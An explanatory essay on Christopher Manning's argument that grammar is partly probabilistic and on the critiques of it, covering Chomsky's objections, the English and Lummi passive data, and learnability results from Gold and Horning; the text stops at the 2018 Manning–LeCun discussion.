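# Christopher Manning's probabilistic view of language and his critique of Chomskyan linguistics

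## Chomsky's objections to probability in grammar and Manning's answers

Christopher Manning is a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University. Since around 2000 he has argued that the grammar of a human language is partly probabilistic, and that linguists should work it out from what people actually say and write. He disagrees with Noam Chomsky, the American linguist whose *Syntactic Structures* (1957) changed how linguists study grammar. Chomsky excludes probability from grammar altogether, and he also holds that much of language is innate. These are separate claims, and in the early 2000s Manning mainly disputed the first.

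Manning came to the dispute as a trained grammarian. As a student in Australia in the mid-1980s, he already thought that computers should learn a language from data instead of following hand-written rules, according to Stanford News' *The linguist who lay the foundation for generative AI*. He completed a Stanford doctorate in linguistics in 1994, working on syntax (how words combine into sentences), according to Stanford HAI's profile *Christopher Manning*. During those years he also worked at Xerox PARC, a corporate laboratory where researchers had begun to analyze digital text statistically. He taught at Carnegie Mellon and Sydney and was back at Stanford by 1999, when he and Hinrich Schütze published a textbook on statistical natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems to handle human language. He also founded the Stanford NLP group.

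### What Chomsky set out to explain

Nearly every adult can produce and understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, with no clear limit on how many. Children develop this ability within their first few years, whatever their background or general intelligence. Chomsky's programme of generative grammar is an attempt to explain both facts.

When Chomsky started out, most American linguists were structuralists, who collected corpora (records of actual speech and writing) and looked for patterns in them. In psychology, B. F. Skinner tried to reduce speech to conditioned responses. For example, a child sees candy, says "candy", gets the candy, and learns to say it again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky conceded in a 1959 review of Skinner's book that what people say is the only data available, but denied that the explanation lies at that level.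 Someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "hanging too low", or bring up last summer's camping trip, depending on what they are thinking.

Chomsky looked for the grammatical system in the speaker's mind. Much of his evidence consists of speakers' judgements about what they cannot say. English speakers turn "The man who is here is tall" into "Is the man who is here tall?" and never into "Is the man who here is tall?" A rule that moved the first "is" to the front would produce the second question, so the right rule has to refer to the structure of the sentence. Speakers also reject "Who did stories about terrify Mary?", though hardly anyone has heard such a sentence or heard a parent correct it.

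Chomsky distinguishes *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge under limits of memory, attention and so on. He discounts recorded speech because it is full of false starts and slips that distort an underlying pattern, much as friction hides the laws of motion in everyday objects. In 1986 he drew a related distinction between *I-language*, the language system in a speaker's mind, and *E-language*, the observable body of speech and writing. The two pairs don't quite match, since performance is an activity and E-language is a way of thinking about its products. Chomsky calls the innate endowment specific to language that all humans share *universal grammar*. Hornstein (1998), in *Noam Chomsky*, gives the analogy behind it, that people talk as fish swim and birds fly, by means of specific structures that are largely a matter of biology.

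Claude Shannon's information theory, a mathematical account of communication built on probabilities, was new and fashionable in the 1950s, and a standard linguistics textbook of 1961 gave it a whole chapter. But Chomsky wrote in 1969 that "the notion 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one". In *Probabilistic Syntax*, a chapter for the 2003 collection *Probabilistic Linguistics*, Manning (2002) says such remarks ended interest in probabilistic methods for syntax. He doesn't hold Chomsky solely responsible, though. The structuralist Martin Joos had already declared in 1950 that linguistics makes no compromise with continuous quantities. Both structuralists and Chomskyans assumed a categorical grammar, in which every sentence is either grammatical or ungrammatical.

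Manning lists three of Chomsky's arguments against probability and contends that none of them sinks the enterprise.

### New York and Dayton, Ohio

"New York" appears in text far more often than "Dayton, Ohio" because of differences between the cities, not because of anything about English. A grammar that favored sentences about New York would therefore treat a fact about geography as a fact about syntax.

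Manning agrees with Chomsky that syntax should leave out facts about the world, such as that people around San Francisco were talking a lot about electricity, housing prices and stocks as he was writing. But what people say also depends on how they choose to express an idea in their language. English speakers readily say "It is unlikely that the company will meet its forecasts" but seldom say "That the company will meet its forecasts is unlikely", although grammarians accept it. Both sentences describe the same situation, so facts about companies can't explain why the first is so much more common. Manning counts this regularity as part of a speaker's knowledge of English.

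The quantity he wants linguists to estimate is

P(form | meaning, context)

which is the probability that a speaker uses a certain form, given the meaning to express and the situation. The conditioning does the work here. Once the meaning is fixed, the fame of New York drops out, because a speaker who wants to mention Dayton will say "Dayton" however rarely anyone wants to.

This answers the objection as Chomsky put it, but at a price that Manning acknowledges. Grammar now has to include preferences, many of which reflect the flow of a conversation, and linguists have traditionally filed those under performance. His reply is that the scope of grammar had already grown to take in facts about meaning and discourse. Something would also still remain on the performance side, such as the effects of a short memory, tiredness or drink. His test for what goes into grammar is whether a principle has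 a linguistic basis, and he expects that a mere preference in one language will commonly turn out to be a strict rule in another. (His main evidence for that comes from passive sentences.)

A defender of the old division could fairly respond to the example about forecasts that a long clause in front of the verb may just be hard to process, in which case the statistic belongs to performance after all. Manning says that a grammar should not stipulate this fact, which should instead follow from general principles about how speakers arrange information. One can still argue over whether those principles are grammar, but either way the example greatly weakens the claim that probabilities can only measure facts about the world.

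### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky's best-known objection rests on a pair of sentences from 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. Chomsky supposed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model, he argued, would therefore rule out both on identical grounds, even though every speaker hears the difference.

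The AT&T researcher Fernando Pereira pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000) that this argument depends on the unstated assumption that a probabilistic model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. A model does this if it estimates a word pair's probability by dividing the pair's count by the total, but this method is known to give bad estimates. Pereira compares it to drawing a wildly bending curve through every point on a graph, which fits those points perfectly but predicts the next one badly. Statisticians avoid the problem by "smoothing", which sets aside some probability for events that have not turned up yet. One such method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was in print in 1953, four years before Chomsky's example.

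Pereira then did the calculation. His model works from left to right and predicts each word from the one before it, so the probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word times the probability of each later word given its predecessor. The trick is that the prediction passes through a hidden class *c*:

P(next word | previous word) = Σ P(next word | *c*) × P(*c* | previous word)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Nobody tells the model what the classes are. An algorithm called expectation-maximization adjusts them, round after round, to make the training text as probable as possible. Suppose that "green" never occurs before "ideas" in the text, but that "new" and "big" do. If "green" otherwise behaves like those words, it will end up sharing classes with them, and "green ideas" will get a reasonable probability with no sighting at all. The classes also keep the model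 small. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs to estimate, whereas 16 classes need about 320,000 numbers.

Pereira used 16 classes and trained the model on newspaper text. Under the model, the grammatical sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than the scrambled one.

This refutes the claim that *any* statistical model must treat the two strings alike, and it does so with a model that looks back only one word, which is about as crude as such models get and which no linguist would offer as a grammar of English. But the calculation doesn't define "grammatical". The probabilities of these two five-word strings differ by a factor of 200,000, but no single probability separates good sentences from bad ones in general. Manning concedes this, following the linguist Steven Abney, because a very long sentence can have an arbitrarily low probability and still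 be perfectly good.

### Getting grammaticality out of probability

Manning tentatively suggests a way to connect the two notions. He starts with the joint probability of a form, a meaning and a context, then sums over all meanings and contexts (called marginalizing) to get the probability of the form alone.

Summing with real-world frequencies would bring New York and Dayton straight back in. Manning therefore proposes a "flat" prior, a distribution that treats all meanings and contexts as equally likely. In his illustration, people in this imaginary world would be as likely to go on holiday to North Dakota as to Paris. Writing U for the flat distribution, the score of a form is

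P(form) = Σ P(form | meaning, context) × U(meaning, context)

and a form is grammatical to the degree that it collects probability in this sum. Applied to Chomsky's pair, the idea has some appeal. In a flat world somebody wants to talk about colorless green ideas as often as about the weather, and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is how an English speaker would put it. It is hard to think of a meaning for which the scrambled version would be anyone's choice.

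Degrees of grammaticality are less of a break with Chomsky than they may look, since he himself wrote in 1955 that an adequate theory "will have to recognize degrees of grammaticalness". A flat prior over meanings is more of a problem, because speakers can express an unlimited number of meanings and no flat distribution exists over an unlimited set of distinct items. One must either limit the set or redefine "flat". Long sentences also remain a problem, because each still gets only a tiny share of the total probability. Comparing only different ways of saying the same thing partly removes the effect of length, but "That the company will meet its forecasts is unlikely" then scores badly because speakers prefer other wordings, although it is grammatical. Preference and grammaticality seem to differ here, and the flat prior does not obviously resolve the mismatch.

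Manning also considers a version that scores each form by its most likely meaning in its most favorable context, because people may do something like this when they judge a sentence. As evidence against this, he says that context strongly affects such judgements and that people do not automatically find the best context. He calls the matter "a difficult question" and says it needs more work. It was still in dispute well over a decade later. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, responded to a 2017 paper in which Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin explored whether the probability of word strings could support an adequate theory of grammar.

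### Recorded speech and the speaker's mind

Chomsky's remaining objection is that probabilities describe the wrong thing, because counts come from E-language and the goal of linguistics is to describe I-language. Manning doesn't rebut this objection separately, but his discussion of other matters contains an answer.

Manning's main answer is that a probability can be a fact about a speaker. Parasitic gaps are a rare construction, found in sentences such as "Which letters did you throw away without reading?", where "reading" has no object of its own. Manning writes that there is some probability that the next sentence he utters will contain one. That probability may differ from the average for English speakers, and it changes with the context and with what he wants to say, but it still "captures an aspect of the behavior of the wetware in our brain". Linguists can also assign probabilities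 to the hidden structures that generative grammarians posit, such as the tree that groups words into phrases, rather than only to visible strings of words. By 2002, researchers had done this for several formal theories of grammar.

Manning also keeps the distinction between I-language and E-language. In a novel he came across the phrase "as least as", where he would have expected "at least as". It could have been a typo, a slip by the author, or a feature of somebody's dialect, and he says that Chomsky's distinction still seems important in sorting these out. One sentence could not settle the question, so he looked for more. Newswire from 1994 had no examples, but 1995 had four and 1996 had two. The web had hundreds, from college professors and an Alaskan fishing captain, and from Australia and South Africa, which made a typo a poor explanation. Here the linguist uses the corpus as evidence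 to infer what speakers know, and the inference is statistical because each example has several possible causes.

This seems a good answer to the objection that probability is the wrong kind of thing to find in a mind, but it is weaker on whether anyone has measured it there. Manning searched about 230 million words to find those six newswire examples, and he admits that studying rare constructions means either relying on intuition or pooling data from many speakers and periods. A frequency pooled over thousands of journalists need not match the probability in any one journalist's head, so inferring one from the other requires assuming that the speakers are alike in the relevant respect.

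### Manning's complaint against both camps

Manning concedes that his pursuit of the phrase "as least as" is what Chomsky once mocked as butterfly collecting, which is pleasant enough but no substitute for a search for explanatory principles. He considers this a serious concern.

Manning argues that generative grammar has produced many deep hypotheses but is "increasingly failing" because they are no longer tied to verifiable data. Its practitioners deliberately exclude frequency from syntax, so they make yes-or-no judgements where the facts are a matter of degree. They invent their example sentences and judge them by intuition. He complains that each new version of the theory covers fewer facts, and that these are further from real usage.

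Manning says corpus linguists have "all the right rhetoric" about objective and falsifiable science but mostly stay on the surface of the language. This is partly because their usual tool lists every occurrence of a chosen word with its surroundings, which works well for "as least as" but badly for a construction that no particular word identifies. He sees the same split in the *Handbook of Mathematical Psychology* of the 1960s. Some authors there modelled visible behavior with simple chains of probabilities, while Chomsky, in another chapter, argued for richer tools to get at deeper structure. Manning wants to put the probabilities on the richer structure. In 2002 this was more a programme than a result, as he acknowledges. He describes probabilistic syntax as little studied and invites readers to join the field early.

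### Two senses of "empiricist"

People often call a position like Manning's "empiricist", which conflates two claims. The first, methodological empiricism, is that a theory of grammar must be tested against data on actual usage. The second is that children learn language without substantial innate knowledge specific to language. Chomsky holds the opposite of the second claim, which is called nativism.

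The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics* (2011) says that linguists in Chomsky's tradition have long applied the label to colleagues who give priority to recorded usage, and that some of those colleagues have adopted it. The entry calls the label misleading because it implies that such linguists deny any role for innate biases in learning, and their position does not include that denial.

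In the 2002 chapter, Manning is plainly an empiricist about method but much more guarded about the mind. He disputes a mathematical argument, used to support innate universal grammar, that children could not learn a grammar from examples alone. But he says that probabilities leave open whether "some, much or none of syntax is innate". And when he defends including preferences in grammar, he quotes with approval a passage by the linguists Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky in which universal grammar supplies the general constraints from which particular languages are built.

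## The 2003 case for soft constraints: English verbs and passives

In "Probabilistic Syntax", Manning argues that categorical theories of grammar claim too much, because they draw a sharp boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences where usage shows a gradual one. His evidence for this comes from English verbs. He also argues that these theories explain too little, because they leave out why speakers choose one grammatical sentence over another, and he supports this with evidence from passive sentences.

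### What "regard" and "consider" allow

Verbs differ in the phrases they can take. "Devour" needs an object, so you can say "Kim devoured the meal" but not "Kim devoured". "Regard" usually takes a noun phrase followed by "as" and another noun phrase. Linguists call such a pattern a subcategorization frame, and a categorical grammar lists the frames each verb allows. Manning checked some of the judgements Carl Pollard and Ivan Sag gave in a 1994 book. He chose their work because they at least made clear, testable claims.

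According to Pollard and Sag, English speakers can say "We consider Kim an acceptable candidate" but not "We consider Kim as an acceptable candidate". They can say "We regard Kim as an acceptable candidate" but not "We regard Kim to be an acceptable candidate". Manning found both of the rejected patterns in the *New York Times*, which had printed "The boys consider her as family" and "neither physicians nor patients regard expense to be a consideration". He found the same with other verbs. Pollard and Sag reject "Kim ended up sent more and more leaflets", but the *Times* had printed that Horatio "ended up flattened on the ground like a fried egg". Manning judges the newspaper's sentences quite good to perfect, and they had probably got past a copy editor, so he doubts that errors or dialect explain them.

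Manning objects to adding the missing frames to the lists, because that would lose a distinction Pollard and Sag captured, between the common frames they accept and the very rare ones they reject. He calculated how often each frame occurred in 300 uses of "regard" from the *Times*. Over three quarters of the complements were "as" plus a noun phrase. Pollard and Sag's line between acceptable and unacceptable frames fell at a frequency of roughly 1 in 100. Manning considers that position fairly arbitrary. A cutoff at 1 in 10 would have allowed only "as" plus a noun phrase and "as" plus an adjective, while one at 1 in 1,000 would have allowed all six frames he charted.

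Manning warns readers not to rely on the exact figures, since rare frames need larger counts and the frequencies vary a lot with the type of text. The sample is very small for judging frames near the 1-in-100 cutoff. One percent of 300 is only three sentences, and a frame that writers use once in 1,000 times would be missing from about three in four samples of this size. The finding that "as" plus a noun phrase dominates is reliable enough for newspaper prose, but the cutoff is only a rough estimate.

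Manning also uses "retire" to show that counting isn't enough. Categorical theories divide the phrases around a verb into arguments, which the verb selects, and adjuncts, such as times and places, which can go with almost any verb. That line is hard to draw for "retire", because people retire from a post, to a ranch, in Mexico, as vice chairman or on a pension. Manning suggests giving each kind of phrase a probability instead. From *Wall Street Journal* text of 1987, he estimates 0.52 for a direct object (companies often retire debt) and 0.05 for a phrase with "from". Yet a time phrase such as "in December" accompanies "retire" about seven times as often as a destination with "to", and linguists still have reasons to call the time phrase the adjunct. For instance, any verb can take one, and it normally comes after the destination. Frequency alone would misclassify these phrases, so the probabilities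 have to supplement a structural analysis.

The boundaries between word classes are also blurred. "Following" began as a form of the verb "follow", but in "Following a telephone call, Winter left" it works like the preposition "after". The usage writer Ernest Gowers insisted in 1948 that it was not a preposition. Under the guidelines for the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of text with marked-up sentence structure, annotators must also label such words as verb forms. Manning thinks such a rule merely hides a change in progress.

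### Passives in English and Lummi

Suppose that a policeman has scolded the speaker, who can report this as "A policeman scolded me" or "I was scolded by a policeman". A categorical grammar of English allows both sentences and goes no further. Manning picks out three preferences that affect the choice:

- The subject should be the agent, the one performing the action.
- The subject should be somebody already under discussion, not somebody new.
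- The subject should be first or second person ("I", "we", "you") if the other participant is third person.

Here the agent preference favors the active. The other two favor the passive, because the speaker is already part of the conversation and the policeman is new to it. In English all three are *soft constraints*, preferences that other preferences can outweigh. Speakers of a language may never break a *hard constraint*.

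In Lummi, a Coast Salish language of the United States and Canada, the preference about person is a hard constraint. Lummi speakers cannot say "The man knows me"; they have to say "I am known by the man". They can say "I know the man" but not "The man is known by me". When both participants are third person, such as a man and a boy, speakers can use either the active or the passive.

In *Soft Constraints Mirror Hard Constraints* (2001), Bresnan, Dingare and Manning looked for the same pattern in English. They used Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between Americans, with sentence structure marked for about a million words. They sorted clauses by who acts on whom and counted the full passives, which name the agent in a phrase with "by".

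| Who acts on whom | Active | Full passive | Share passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second person on first or second | 179 | 0 | 0% |
| First or second person on third | 6,246 | 0 | 0% |
| Third person on third | 3,110 | 39 | 1.24% |
| Third person on first or second | 472 | 14 | 2.89% |

English speakers tend to follow the pattern that Lummi requires. However, this result depends on only 53 passives in about 10,000 clauses, and some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. If the 6,246 clauses in the second row had the same passive rate as clauses in which a third person acts on a third person, they would have included about 77 passives, so the zero there is very unlikely to be chance. In the last row, the same rate would have produced six passives instead of 14, a much smaller difference and therefore weaker evidence.

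The researchers excluded short passives such as "I was scolded" because the agent's person is not always clear. But Manning reports 114 with a first- or second-person subject and 348 with a third-person subject, and he says their agents are overwhelmingly third person. If we count all these agents as third person, the passive rates in the last two rows rise to about 11% and 21%. This offers some reassurance, since the rate still roughly doubles with far larger counts.

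A more serious problem is that "I" and "you" always refer to people in the conversation, so a preference for familiar subjects could produce much of this pattern without any constraint about person. Manning acknowledges that whether information is old or new matters more than person in English, and says the team left it for later because it is much harder to classify. The counts therefore show a preference in English that resembles the Lummi rule, but they don't show that person causes it.

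Bresnan and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, Squamish, a relative of Lummi. Its speakers must use the passive when a third person acts on "you". When a third person acts on "me", they may use the active, though the passive is more common. The linguist Talmy Givón had made a similar argument in 1979 about Krio, which doesn't allow indefinite subjects such as "a man", whereas English speakers only tend to avoid them. He put the tendency at 100% in Krio and 90% in English, and complained that a Chomskyan would have to count the same fact as competence in Krio and performance in English.

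### How weaker constraints can win

A grammar with soft constraints needs a way to combine them. Manning illustrates one way with a log-linear model, in which each constraint has a weight and a sentence's score is the sum of the weights of the constraints it satisfies. He chose the weights below for the example and did not estimate them from data.

| Constraint | Weight | "A policeman scolded me" | "I was scolded by a policeman" |
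|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is subject | 4 | satisfied | violated |
| Old information is subject | 3 | violated | satisfied |
| First or second person is subject | 2 | violated | satisfied |
| Score | | 4 | 5 |

The log of each sentence's probability is its score minus a constant, log Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

log P(active) = 4 − log Z

log P(passive) = 3 + 2 − log Z = 5 − log Z

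With only two sentences to choose from, Z = e⁴ + e⁵ ≈ 54.6 + 148.4 = 203.0. This gives

P(active) = 54.6 / 203.0 ≈ 0.27

P(passive) = 148.4 / 203.0 ≈ 0.73

The heaviest constraint favors the active, but the passive is chosen nearly three times out of four because the two lighter constraints "gang up" and together outweigh it, which neither could do alone. If the policeman scolds Fred instead, and Fred is already under discussion, both participants are third person, so the person constraint no longer favors either sentence. The weights then favor the active by 4 to 3, and its probability rises to 0.73.

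A strict ranking cannot produce this result. In Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky developed in the early 1990s, all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently. The highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes two sentences decides between them, no matter how many lower-ranked constraints favor the other sentence. If "agent is subject" ranked highest, speakers would always use the active. The theory also predicts a single output for each input, but English speakers use both the active and the passive.

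Bresnan and colleagues used a compromise called stochastic Optimality Theory. Each constraint has a position on a numerical scale, and random variation shifts it slightly every time somebody speaks, so constraints that are close together sometimes swap places. In their English grammar, the constraint against passives sits six points above the constraint against third-person subjects, so swaps are rare. The model produces 2.79% passives when a third person acts on a first or second person, close to the 2.89% in the Switchboard corpus. In their Lummi grammar, the order is reversed and the gap exceeds ten points, which makes the passive effectively obligatory. They had no comparable Lummi corpus, so they trained that grammar on simulated percentages derived from published descriptions.

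In Stochastic Optimality Theory, constraints can't truly gang up, because on each occasion the highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes the sentences still determines the choice. But the theory does limit which languages are possible. The constraint against third-person subjects always has a higher base position than the one against first- and second-person subjects, so no grammar can yield an "anti-Lummi" whose speakers must say "The man is known by me". In a log-linear model the constraints can gang up, but Manning admits that by 2002 there had been little research on how to build in such limits. This matters because he takes seriously the worry that a model with enough adjustable numbers could fit any language, and so fail to explain why human languages have the grammars they do.

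The Switchboard counts don't show ganging up, either. When a third person acts on a first or second person, under 3% of the clauses are full passives, so in real English the agent constraint seems to outweigh the other two combined. For actual cases, Manning cites work by others on syntax and speech sounds, which he calls only "some evidence".

### Could the soft constraints just be noise?

A traditional linguist could reply that competence contains only hard constraints and that people sometimes produce ungrammatical sentences because performance is noisy. Manning answers that nobody could then tell where the grammar ends and the noise begins, as the arbitrary cutoff for "regard" suggests. His second answer, which he considers stronger, is that the supposed noise follows patterns that are grammatical rules in other languages. Linguists would have to attribute the English preference about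 person to performance and treat it as unrelated to the Lummi rule about person. He adds that they usually leave the noise unspecified, in which case their theory makes no predictions about usage.

The argument from the cutoff seems weak. A boundary can exist even if it is hard to find, and a defender of categorical grammar can accept "regard expense to be a consideration" as grammatical but rare. The argument from Lummi is much better, since random slips would not favor "I" as a subject.

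The defender could instead argue, without appealing to noise, that English grammar supplies both the active and the passive, and that speakers choose between them for reasons of communication. Over generations, such a habit might become a rule, as perhaps happened in Lummi. The English tendency and the Lummi rule would then have a common cause, though only the rule would belong to grammar. Bresnan and colleagues know this account from functional linguistics, which explains grammar by how people use it. They object that conventional generative syntax has no mechanism for turning a habit into a rule. In their model, the change happens when a constraint moves along the scale. If it moves steadily past a competing constraint, the new form should spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which is what historical linguists often find. This is a good reason to prefer one model for both languages,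 though it doesn't show that speakers' minds work that way.

Frederick Newmeyer defended the older division between grammar and usage in *Grammar is Grammar and Usage is Usage* (2003). He also questioned whether most corpus frequencies bear on any individual's competence, a problem that applies to both the pooled Switchboard counts and Manning's newswire searches.

### Charles Yang's review

The most detailed criticism came from Charles Yang, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who builds probabilistic models of language learning himself. In *The great number crunch* (2008), he reviewed the volume containing Manning's chapter. He accepts that probability belongs in a full theory of language and cognition, but denies that this makes grammar itself probabilistic.

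Some of Yang's objections have little bearing on Manning's argument. For example, he criticizes other contributors' claims about word frequency and sound change, and warns that people in rating tasks tend to give graded answers even about plainly categorical concepts such as "even number". The warning about ratings doesn't apply to Manning, who counted what people wrote and said. Yang also argues that the editors misread history. In a 1955 manuscript Chomsky had proposed sorting words into categories by statistical clustering, and from 1969 William Labov used statistics to study variation while endorsing generative grammar. This complicates Manning's account of how Chomsky's remarks ended interest in probabilistic syntax, but doesn't affect his evidence about verbs and passives.

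Yang's response to Manning's figures for "retire" is "just add your numbers to my rules". Yang argues that the frames came from categorical linguistics, and that if speakers choose among discrete options with certain probabilities, there is nothing wrong with studying the options. Manning would agree with part of this, since he says that one can add probabilities to any existing theory. But Yang assumes that the categorical linguist has the right list of options, and Pollard and Sag did not. A probability for the passive also wouldn't, by itself, explain why speakers use the passive more often when they are the ones acted on.

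Yang's most serious objection is that graded behavior can come from a discrete system. Gregor Mendel inferred discrete units of inheritance from the statistical distribution of traits in his plants. Yang recognizes his son's face faster than his cousin's, probably because he sees it more often, but that reveals nothing about how he recognizes faces. In the same way, a categorical grammar could produce graded usage when it interacts with memory, perception and other mental systems, so we can't infer directly from graded usage that the grammar itself is graded.

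The Lummi comparison is Manning's best answer, because it ties a tendency in English to something that is uncontroversially part of the grammar in Lummi. The review does not discuss it. Yang could still reply that the preference for agents as subjects may come from outside the grammar, since Bresnan and colleagues ultimately trace it to discourse and human cognitive biases.

Yang also faults Manning for presenting the learning algorithm behind stochastic Optimality Theory without mentioning a 2002 critique by Frank Keller and Ash Asudeh. They had objected that its developers tested it on its training data and that it cannot learn some datasets. The match between 2.79% and 2.89% likewise shows that the model can reproduce the Switchboard counts, but nobody had shown that it could predict new ones. Keller and Asudeh's criticism doesn't apply to log-linear models, which use other methods to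 find their weights.

Finally, Yang objects to counting only corpora as "verifiable linguistic data", since linguists can check one another's judgements too. Frequencies in the *Wall Street Journal* hardly carry over to conversations with children. Above all, a theory of grammar has to separate possible sentences from impossible ones, and a possible but rare sentence may be as absent from a corpus as an impossible one. Manning's own evidence supports Yang here. Switchboard has no full passives with a first-person agent, but "He was hired by me" is good English, and Bresnan and colleagues quote it from a book of interviews by Studs Terkel. Their evidence that the equivalent is impossible in Lummi comes from linguists' descriptions of the language, not from counts. Comparing soft and hard constraints therefore requires judgements as well as corpora.

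## Whether grammar can be learned: from formal proofs to neural networks

English speakers often shorten "want to" to "wanna", as in "When do you wanna laugh?" But they can't say "Who do you wanna laugh?" to mean "Who do you want to laugh?" Nobody teaches children this, yet in experiments children under four judge such sentences much as adults do. Chomsky's followers use cases like this to support the poverty of the stimulus argument, which holds that what children hear is too little to determine the grammar they acquire, so part of it must be innate.

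Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. (The lead author is Xiulin Yang, not the Charles Yang who reviewed Manning's chapter.) A child has to pick the right grammar from a set of candidates, but what the child hears is finite and noisy and fits many of them. Children reliably pick the right one anyway. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do that, so children must have biases specific to language. The argument depends mostly on the inference from "it isn't obvious how" to "must", which Manning disputed.

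### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. M. Gold proved a theorem that seemed to justify the move. His learner receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses after each one which language it is. Nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. The learner succeeds if, for every candidate language and every order in which the sentences might arrive, it settles on the correct language after some finite time and never changes its guess. Gold showed that no learner can do this, even for finite-state languages, which are among the simplest kinds mathematicians study.

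To see why, suppose that every sentence is just "ha", repeated some number of times. One candidate language allows only "ha", another allows up to two repetitions, another up to three, and so on, while a final candidate has no limit. A speaker of the unlimited language can keep saying "ha" until the learner guesses the one-word language, which it must eventually do because that guess might be right. The speaker can then add "ha ha" until the learner guesses the two-word language, and continue this way forever. A learner can avoid this by guessing the unlimited language early, but if there is a limit after all, no sentence it hears will show that it is wrong.

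Linguists combined this with the accepted view that children get few corrections and mostly ignore them. According to Manning, the combination became a formal foundation for assuming that universal grammar is innate. He thinks this argument can be undermined in several ways. Adults give children some hints, for instance by failing to understand them. Gold's standard of success is also very strict. In 1969 Jerome Feldman and colleagues showed that a learner can learn much richer classes of language from examples alone if it only has to reject each wrong grammar eventually.

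Manning's main objection is that Gold's proof allows for a devious speaker who holds back ordinary sentences for as long as they like, which real speakers don't do.

### When silence counts as evidence

James Horning dropped this assumption in 1969. In his setting, each grammar assigns probabilities to sentences, and the speaker produces sentences at those rates. The learner starts with a countable class of grammars (one whose members could in principle be numbered) and a prior, which gives each grammar a probability before any sentence arrives. Horning proved that under these conditions a learner can acquire the grammar from positive examples alone, because sentences that never turn up provide implicit negative evidence.

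Suppose that grammar A gives some construction 1% of all sentences, while grammar B forbids it and is otherwise the same. If A is correct, the probability of hearing 500 sentences in a row without the construction is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

Under B, the probability of the silence is 1, so the silence is about 150 times more probable under B. A learner who began with no preference should now strongly favor B.

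The learner's prior can delay the shift to B. In *Probabilistic models of language processing and acquisition* (2006), the psychologist Nick Chater and Manning note that a grammar with an extra constraint is more complex, so it typically starts with a lower prior. If the learner initially favors A by 1,000 to 1, it still favors A by nearly 7 to 1 after 500 sentences without the construction that B forbids. The odds become even after about 690 such sentences, and after 1,000 they favor B by about 23 to 1. Chater and Manning use this kind of calculation to define a constraint as unlearnable from a given amount of data when the evidence for it isn't enough to overcome its prior.

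Learning rare constructions takes longer but is still feasible. If A predicts the construction once in 100,000 sentences, the learner needs about 500,000 sentences to get the same evidence. Estimates of what children hear by age five range from 6 million to 60 million words. At five words per sentence, even 10 million words is 2 million sentences.

A harder problem is knowing how often the missing sentence should have occurred. A categorical grammar that permits a construction doesn't predict how often it will occur, so the sentence's absence isn't evidence against that grammar. A probabilistic grammar does predict a frequency, but the learner also has to allow for what people want to talk about. Hardly any child hears "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but a child who concluded that it is ungrammatical would be wrong. The learner therefore needs something like the probability of a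 form given the meaning, which Manning proposed.

Horning's proof also assumes that sentences arrive independently, but sentences in a conversation clearly depend on each other. Manning admits that such proofs will never exactly fit real-world conditions. Chater and Paul Vitányi later removed the independence assumption, but their learner must find the shortest possible description of everything it has heard. Real learners would have to settle for a fairly short one, and there are no comparable theorems about them.

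The learner also has to start with a prior, which sets the grammars it considers and how probable each one is. A nativist can say that this prior is universal grammar. Horning's result refutes the claim that learning from positive examples is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that a child could do it with no innate knowledge of language.

Manning's 2002 chapter left open how much of syntax is innate. Chater and Manning describe learning as choosing the best model "given innate constraints" and experience. They call the probabilistic framework "equally compatible with nativism" and note that some researchers use it to set the parameters of a Chomskyan universal grammar. In their abstract, they describe recent work as "undermining" arguments from the poverty of the stimulus. In the article itself, they more cautiously call the argument's status unclear, partly because researchers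 disagree about whether children's input is poor at all.

### Finding phrases in unlabelled text

A program that learns grammar is more persuasive than a theorem about ideal learners. By 2006 programs could learn small artificial languages but had great trouble with real text. Most researchers therefore trained their systems on sentences whose structure experts had already marked, and children presumably don't get such markings.

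Sorting words into classes by their neighbors, much as Pereira's model had done, was easier. Between 2002 and 2004 Dan Klein and Manning extended this to phrases. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", the words "fell in September" form a phrase that the single word "shrank" could replace, whereas no single word could replace "payrolls fell in". Their program grouped candidate phrases by the words inside them and the words on either side.

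They combined this with a model of which words depend on which. Besides counts of co-occurring words, that model needed biases toward links between nearby words and toward words with few dependents. They adjusted both models using expectation-maximization, which Pereira had also used. According to Chater and Manning, the combined system got over 80% of its decisions about phrases right on hand-parsed English text.

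They don't report a baseline for that figure, which makes it hard to judge. English phrases tend to branch to the right, so a program that always grouped words that way would also make many correct decisions. Chater and Manning say the system had no labelled examples and no "language-specific biases", but it clearly had some biases, such as a preference for short links. That preference might come from limited memory, in which case it isn't the kind of innate knowledge Chomsky had in mind. Still, the system needed some structure to get started, and Manning later defended building such structure in.

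### Manning and LeCun on built-in structure

On February 2, 2018, Manning and Yann LeCun, of Facebook and New York University, met at Stanford to discuss what innate structure engineers should build into neural networks. Both also drew on how people learn. LeCun is best known for convolutional networks, image-recognition systems with the built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Abigail See, who moderated the discussion, recorded their arguments in *deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018).

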